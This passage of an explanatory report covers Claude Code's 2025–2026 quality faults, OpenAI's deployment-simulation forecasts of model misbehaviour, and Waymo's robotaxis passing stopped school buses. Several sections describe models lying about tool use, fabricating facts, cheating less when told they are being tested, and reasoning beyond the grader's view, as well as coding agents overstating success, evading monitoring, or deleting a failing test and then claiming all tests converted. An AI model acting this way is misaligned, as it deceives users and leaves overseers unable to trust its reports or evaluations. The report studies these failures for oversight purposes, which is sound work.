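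A fault that affects few sessions can be hard to detect in the overall complaint rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of sessions lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the 5% of sessions it affects. Out of 100,000 sessions, complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,050, which could easily be chance. Among the 5,000 affected sessions, they rise from 50 to 100, which would be easy to notice. But the company would have to count those sessions separately, and before it found the bug it had no particular reason to group sessions by idle time.

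Complaints also lag behind faults. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April. But that week, VentureBeat described a growing number of developers accusing the company of degrading Claude, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the same complaint across online forums. People need time to compare experiences, and some may still have been running an older version. Or something else may have been wrong.

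The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), she analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude, which used to read files and gather context before making changes, now tended to edit first. Cherny replied in early April in a Hacker News post under the name bcherny. He pointed out that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users in February, so its absence from saved files did not show that Claude had stopped reasoning.

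This was a fair objection to one part of the analysis, but Laurenzo also dated most of the fall in reasoning to before the end of February, earlier than any of the three changes. Cherny named one other possible cause, "adaptive thinking", a setting introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason. In a later reply to a user who had already chosen high effort, he reported that Claude had made up facts on turns where it produced no reasoning, and that turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user found that this helped enormously, but the user who had sent in the transcripts still got poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so the three changes it lists may not explain everything users noticed.

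Some complaints may have had no technical cause. Axios raised the possibility that people had grown used to an impressive tool and begun to notice its flaws. Outside measurements were inconclusive. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security firm TrustedSec, which measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. It also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, barely more than the 51% for an older model, Opus 4.1.

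### The faults of August and September 2025

Claude's responses had also become worse seven months earlier, because of three faults in Anthropic's serving software. Anthropic described the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first bug began on 5 August 2025 and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message, and some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server.

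A second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. It sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. For example, when a line of code almost certainly needed a closing bracket, the software could have to pick from unlikely alternatives. Engineers exposed this fault when they removed an earlier workaround that had been hiding it, because they believed they had fixed the cause.

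The company's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Early complaints looked like normal variation, as they did in 2026.

Anthropic promised three remedies in 2025: building evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, running continuous quality checks on the systems customers use, and developing better tools for investigating users' reports.

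The first two remedies from 2025 could have caught the problem with the length limit if Anthropic had run the checks through Claude Code with its full system prompt. They would have revealed little about the effort setting, because the company already knew that medium effort gave worse results. To catch the caching bug, a test needed to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns. A check on the API alone would have found nothing wrong. Better tools for tracing complaints were the most promising remedy for the caching bug, but even with users' reports, Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The 2025 remedies were mostly aimed at the serving software, but the next faults appeared in the harness.

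### The delay and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but Anthropic took almost five weeks to reverse the effort change and seven to publish a full explanation. Until then, its public answers were brief. In mid-April it declined to answer specific questions from Fortune (2026). When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic referred it to a 6 March post in which Cherny explained how to change the effort setting.

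Nolan reported that some users felt "gaslit" because the company had implied that nothing was wrong. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, welcomed the postmortem but said "a month to get this out is crummy". Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that when a supplier doesn't announce changes, developers can't tell whether a problem lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, wanted companies to acknowledge a problem while still investigating it.

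Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open, telling Nolan that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded but that the models were not to blame.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power, which was scarce. The company denied this and wrote in the postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models". That is consistent with the evidence if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic chose to lower the default effort knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat. Less reasoning and shorter stored conversations save computing power for the company and time for users, so it is impossible to tell from the changes alone which motive mattered more.

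### The new measures

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. This should expose problems with default settings and prompts, but might not have exposed the caching bug, which stayed hidden in most command-line sessions of the public version too.

The company also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of each line. Of the promised remedies, this one best fits the fault it addresses, because engineers found the harm from the length limit with such a test. Testing combinations of lines is harder. Anthropic said the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, and a prompt with 20 instructions has 190 pairs to test.

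Anthropic will add waiting periods and staged rollouts for changes that could make Claude less capable. A staged rollout would make complaints much easier to interpret, because the company could compare users who have the change with users who don't. But somebody first has to recognise that a change carries this risk, and the engineers who wrote the caching change saw it as an efficiency improvement. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and the serving faults still got through, so the result also depends on what the company measures during the rollout.

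Automated code review has since become more important. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code by October 2026, and that the team said nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Anthropic is giving its automated reviewer access to more repositories, which addresses one reason the reviewer missed the caching bug.

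An update in July 2026 showed that approval from its own staff could still mislead Anthropic. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask the user a question, and the version released on 1 July let it continue by itself if the user had not answered within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). Thariq, the Anthropic engineer responsible, explained on Hacker News that questions had been holding up long jobs and that colleagues had liked the change. But some users had been relying on the questions as a safety check. Thariq apologised for leaving the change out of the public list of updates and for switching it on for everyone. Anthropic then made it optional.

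## OpenAI's attempt to forecast misbehaviour before release

OpenAI learned from users' complaints that its GPT-4o update flattered people, and Anthropic learned the same way that Claude Code had become forgetful. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for finding some such problems before release. In *deployment simulation*, the new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what the released model did.

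OpenAI's usual safety tests can't forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. They show whether a new model handles hard cases better, but OpenAI warned in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that error rates on them do not represent those in average traffic.

### How the simulation works

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
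2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any that matter to the list, write a grading prompt for each kind, and freeze the prompts. A language model applies them to every new reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
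5. If the company releases the model, apply the same frozen prompts to real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

OpenAI wants to know *r*_c(X), the rate at which a candidate model X will show a type of misbehaviour *c* when it answers its own users. Its forecast is *r*_c(X → Y), the rate when X answers the users of the current model, Y. The two rates can differ because people start asking for different things, or because the simulated setting doesn't match the real one.

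The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a person would react to the new model over many messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing the output of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 is the stricter test.

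### Large changes and small ones

A company deciding on a release mainly wants to know what will get worse. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the categories, so there are 27 changes in rate to predict across the three new releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

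Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. The failure rate on those prompts was 0.0% for every model, so the test could not show a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10. But the extremism result still matters, because real cases rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and Challenging Prompts missed the rise.

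Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is little better than tossing a coin. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so a developer can't assume that any given forecast has a 92% chance of being right.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

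The correlation between the forecasts and the actual rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

### The preregistered test

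Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. The main one was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's behaviour better than simply assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the behaviour then occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the forecast's penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The penalty is larger when the forecast made the observed count less likely. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test therefore did not support the main hypothesis (p = 0.66).

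The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

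The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the assumption of no change would have missed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast suggested that this problem was almost solved, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The simulation also missed a rise in replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, one of the harms alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

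The scoring rule gives a lot of weight to common behaviours, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts added more to the simulation's error than the whole margin by which it lost to the old rate. A different result in that one category could therefore have reversed the outcome. The simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming that rates will stay the same is hard to beat when they change little, but it can never predict a new problem.

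Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After its release, they registered a new set from an improved simulation on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. After looking, they found two errors in their comparison figures, both of which had favoured their own method. With the errors corrected, the simulation outperformed rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8.

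The paper discloses all of this. OpenAI's announcement mentions the preregistration but not that the main hypothesis failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% figure but omits the failed test and the 21-fold error.

### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could simulate it on conversations from its own users. This separates the two possible causes of error. For any category,

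*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast divided by the actual rate. The first factor on the right measures the effect of using older conversations, because it compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use. The second factor measures the effect of the simulated environment, because it compares the simulation with reality for the same users.

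The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore account for at least an eightfold underestimate of calculator hacking (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8).

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since addressed this. OpenAI calls the finding good news, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. That seems right, but the company has not published new ChatGPT forecasts to show that the fix worked. A simulation that runs on different software could also miss faults like those in Claude Code.

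The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck, and fixing only the environment will make the forecast worse.

In the typical category, misbehaviour rates also varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing system prompts during those weeks, so users' habits may explain only part of this variation. Williams and colleagues had used long periods of past traffic and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

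### Models that recognise a test

Simulation may also have the advantage that real conversations don't look like tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test or real use. They had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

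| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copy of the model mostly relied on obvious clues to identify tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulation therefore largely removed the clues from ordinary chats.

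A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in agent safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested didn't significantly change the results, but telling it what the test was for did, and naming the right purpose had the opposite effect to naming a wrong one. Some of the models may have failed because they guessed the purpose wrongly.

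Other models do behave better when they know they are being tested. In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who used only obvious tests could badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

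Models also appear to be growing more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had influenced a substantial choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests (Transformer).

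### Graders that read the model's reasoning

The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the accuracy of the grading. For the misalignment categories, the grader reads the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. For example, the grader counts a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

If a future model does the same thing without writing the thought down, the grader may miss it. The forecast would then be too low, and so would the rate measured after release, because OpenAI uses the same grader for both. The two numbers could match even if both were wrong, so comparing them tests the simulation but not the grader.

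The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, including visible reasoning, are weakening. OpenAI expects the same of its own models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write.

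### What a sample can say about rare events

Even a perfect grader can't find a fault that never occurs in the sample. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies. The chance that *n* independent replies include no case of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

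For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If 100,000 replies contain no case, the true rate is probably below about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. At that rate, 100 million replies could still contain up to 3,000 cases. The bound assumes that the grader detects every case. If it detects only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed they would notice a new kind in their audit only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, this gives a threshold of 0.00286%, almost the same as the simple rule gives for 100,000 replies. They found no new kind of misbehaviour above that threshold.

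The evidence that the audit would notice a new fault comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that release. The fault was fairly common, so this case doesn't show how well the audit would detect rarer ones.

OpenAI says its method works only for misbehaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages. A simulation would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. That could help with known dangers, but not with a failure that depends on a new feature absent from the old conversations.

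OpenAI still uses adversarial tests to look for rare and severe failures. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Conversations the study left out

The main study included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the API, and users of the coding agent Codex. People may be more likely to use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations where a bad answer matters most. Checking the forecasts after release could not reveal this, because the researchers excluded the same traffic from the post-release data.

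Agents are harder to simulate than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

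They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% when it had all of it. A perfect imitation would score 50%. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might detect differences that this one missed. The record of the original task also becomes less useful when the new model takes a different approach, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

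When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 itself in this way, the simulated misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. They forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but published no real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with the forecast.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to publish in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each.

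In the main paper's comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat forecasts give a useful rough picture of which faults are common, but they are too inaccurate to settle a close comparison between two models.

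The old conversations could still reveal a new fault. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done so. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as outsiders would have to, made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. In six categories related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

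Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models had also been audited with Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats might therefore reveal something about how a model behaves in more dangerous situations, or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI's models because it is one itself. Repeating the test with a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

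Only OpenAI could check the WildChat forecasts against real rates, and it did so only for its own models. For another company's model, an outsider would get a number without knowing how far off it was likely to be. (A later section covers what outsiders can learn from company data.)

Outsiders have started to collect records of coding agents in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted all the tests. These rates describe agents that people were already using, but a researcher could use the same records to simulate a new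 agent.

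## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In September 2025 a software update led some of Waymo's driverless taxis to pass stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By autumn 2025 it also carried passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but they repeatedly broke the law on stopping for school buses.

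American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On an undivided road, this usually applies to traffic in both directions, because children may cross in front of the bus.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident (Michigan Public, 2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that there had been other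 such incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the cause. The company's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before. As with the caching bug in Claude Code, the fault came from a combination of parts, in this case the feature and the new predictions.

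Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo could in principle have returned the cars to the release from before 20 August, but its chronology does not include a rollback.

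The Austin school district used cameras on its buses to document 19 violations by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and late November. In one, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district said that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Five incidents took place in November after Waymo had told the district about software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout lasted until November 17.

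The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused to pause. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the company did not explain why, and that another incident followed on 1 December.

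Waymo's recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. The company reported 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

### What a software recall does

Waymo's December recall did not change any cars on the road, because Waymo owns its whole fleet and had updated every affected car more than three weeks before it filed the recall. When a carmaker recalls a car for faulty brakes, it writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer.

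The recall put a description of the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, so NHTSA can later check Waymo's performance against it. If incidents continue, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

A recall report also covers only the defect the company has identified. Waymo's remedy stops the software from putting "don't block the bus" ahead of "stay still for the bus", and the same update made other improvements around school buses. A car that passed a bus for an unrelated reason could do so again even with the remedy correctly installed.

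### The question to a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened from video. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate.)

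The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, followed by a car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

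Remote assistance is meant to let a person elsewhere give the car information or advice when the software can't resolve a situation by itself. It is often useful. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica later that month, causing minor injuries, a remote worker called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb.

In Austin, the car correctly stopped for the school bus, then drove past it after a remote worker wrongly answered that the bus's signals were off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars stop correctly for 1,000 buses with active signals and ask a remote worker for help at each one. If the workers wrongly answer "no" 1% of the time, ten cars will drive past a bus that they would have waited for without asking. Asking a second worker would catch most of these errors if the two made mistakes independently, but a poor camera image could mislead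 both.

Waymo could instead let a remote worker's answer make the car more cautious but never less. Cars would then get stuck in front of a parked bus whose stop arm had jammed, so Waymo would need a way to release them. Requiring the worker to confirm that the stop arm has folded in might be enough.

*NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), a report in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, has a headline that goes further than the NTSB has. The NTSB's account is preliminary, gives no probable cause and does not explain why the worker said no. Waymo also chose the wording of the question and let a single answer settle it. Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had asked about the role of remote assistance at stopped buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

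The January event probably had little to do with the defect behind the recall, since the car stayed where it was until it received an answer. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). Phil Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

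### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, which NHTSA has not yet determined.

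"Most" is hard to interpret without dates and totals, and the total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 weeks of school passed between the fix and the opening of the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over both periods, more than half would fall after the fix even if it had cut the weekly rate by 70%. Growth in Waymo's mileage would push that share up further. But if the agency stopped counting in late January, for example, the count would include only about six school weeks after the fix, and a majority in those weeks would mean that the weekly rate had gone up.

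NHTSA's definition was also broader than the recall's. It asked Waymo for every case in which a car passed a bus that was loading, unloading or about to do either, whatever the cause. The January event counts under that definition.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This suggests improvement, because the company had received 12 in seven weeks the previous autumn. But not every incident leads to a citation, as the first case in Waymo's own chronology shows, and the summer holidays took up part of the period. Waymo and NHTSA could both be right if most of the later incidents took place between the fix and the end of March.

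The useful figure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. In its December letter, NHTSA asked how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. Waymo had said that its updated cars did better than human drivers in this situation, and its safety board had looked at how often people pass buses before deciding on the recall. Waymo's claim is plausible, given that five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street during a single stop. Education Week (2026) reports that some of the districts' videos show human drivers passing buses alongside the Waymos. But neither group's rate can be calculated from videos of violations, because they leave out the vehicles that stopped.

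### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

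Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 183. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The figures count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records. Since Waymo tends to drive in the busier parts of a city, where crashes are more common, it weights the human crash rate by where its cars go. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human injury crash rate to match. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

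The comparison has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety features. The comparison can't adjust for time of day. The human figures leave out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so any freeway driving in Waymo's total would make its cars look safer by comparison. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare reliably. At the national average of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four over this distance.

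The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record independently, though it too relied on the company's mileage figures. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, because companies had to report even trivial bumps. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

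The results varied by city. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher. The Austin result comes from a small sample in the first year of service there, and Waymo's later figures for the city, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The San Francisco result may look worse partly because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting for the streets where Waymo operates. Judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective, and Teoh and colleagues say the method can't keep up as fleets grow. No other company publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for a similar comparison. (The crash-reporting rules come up again in a later section.)

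Neither study is perfect, but errors as large as critics have suggested would not turn an 82% reduction in injury crashes into an increase.

### Safer on average, wrong at the bus

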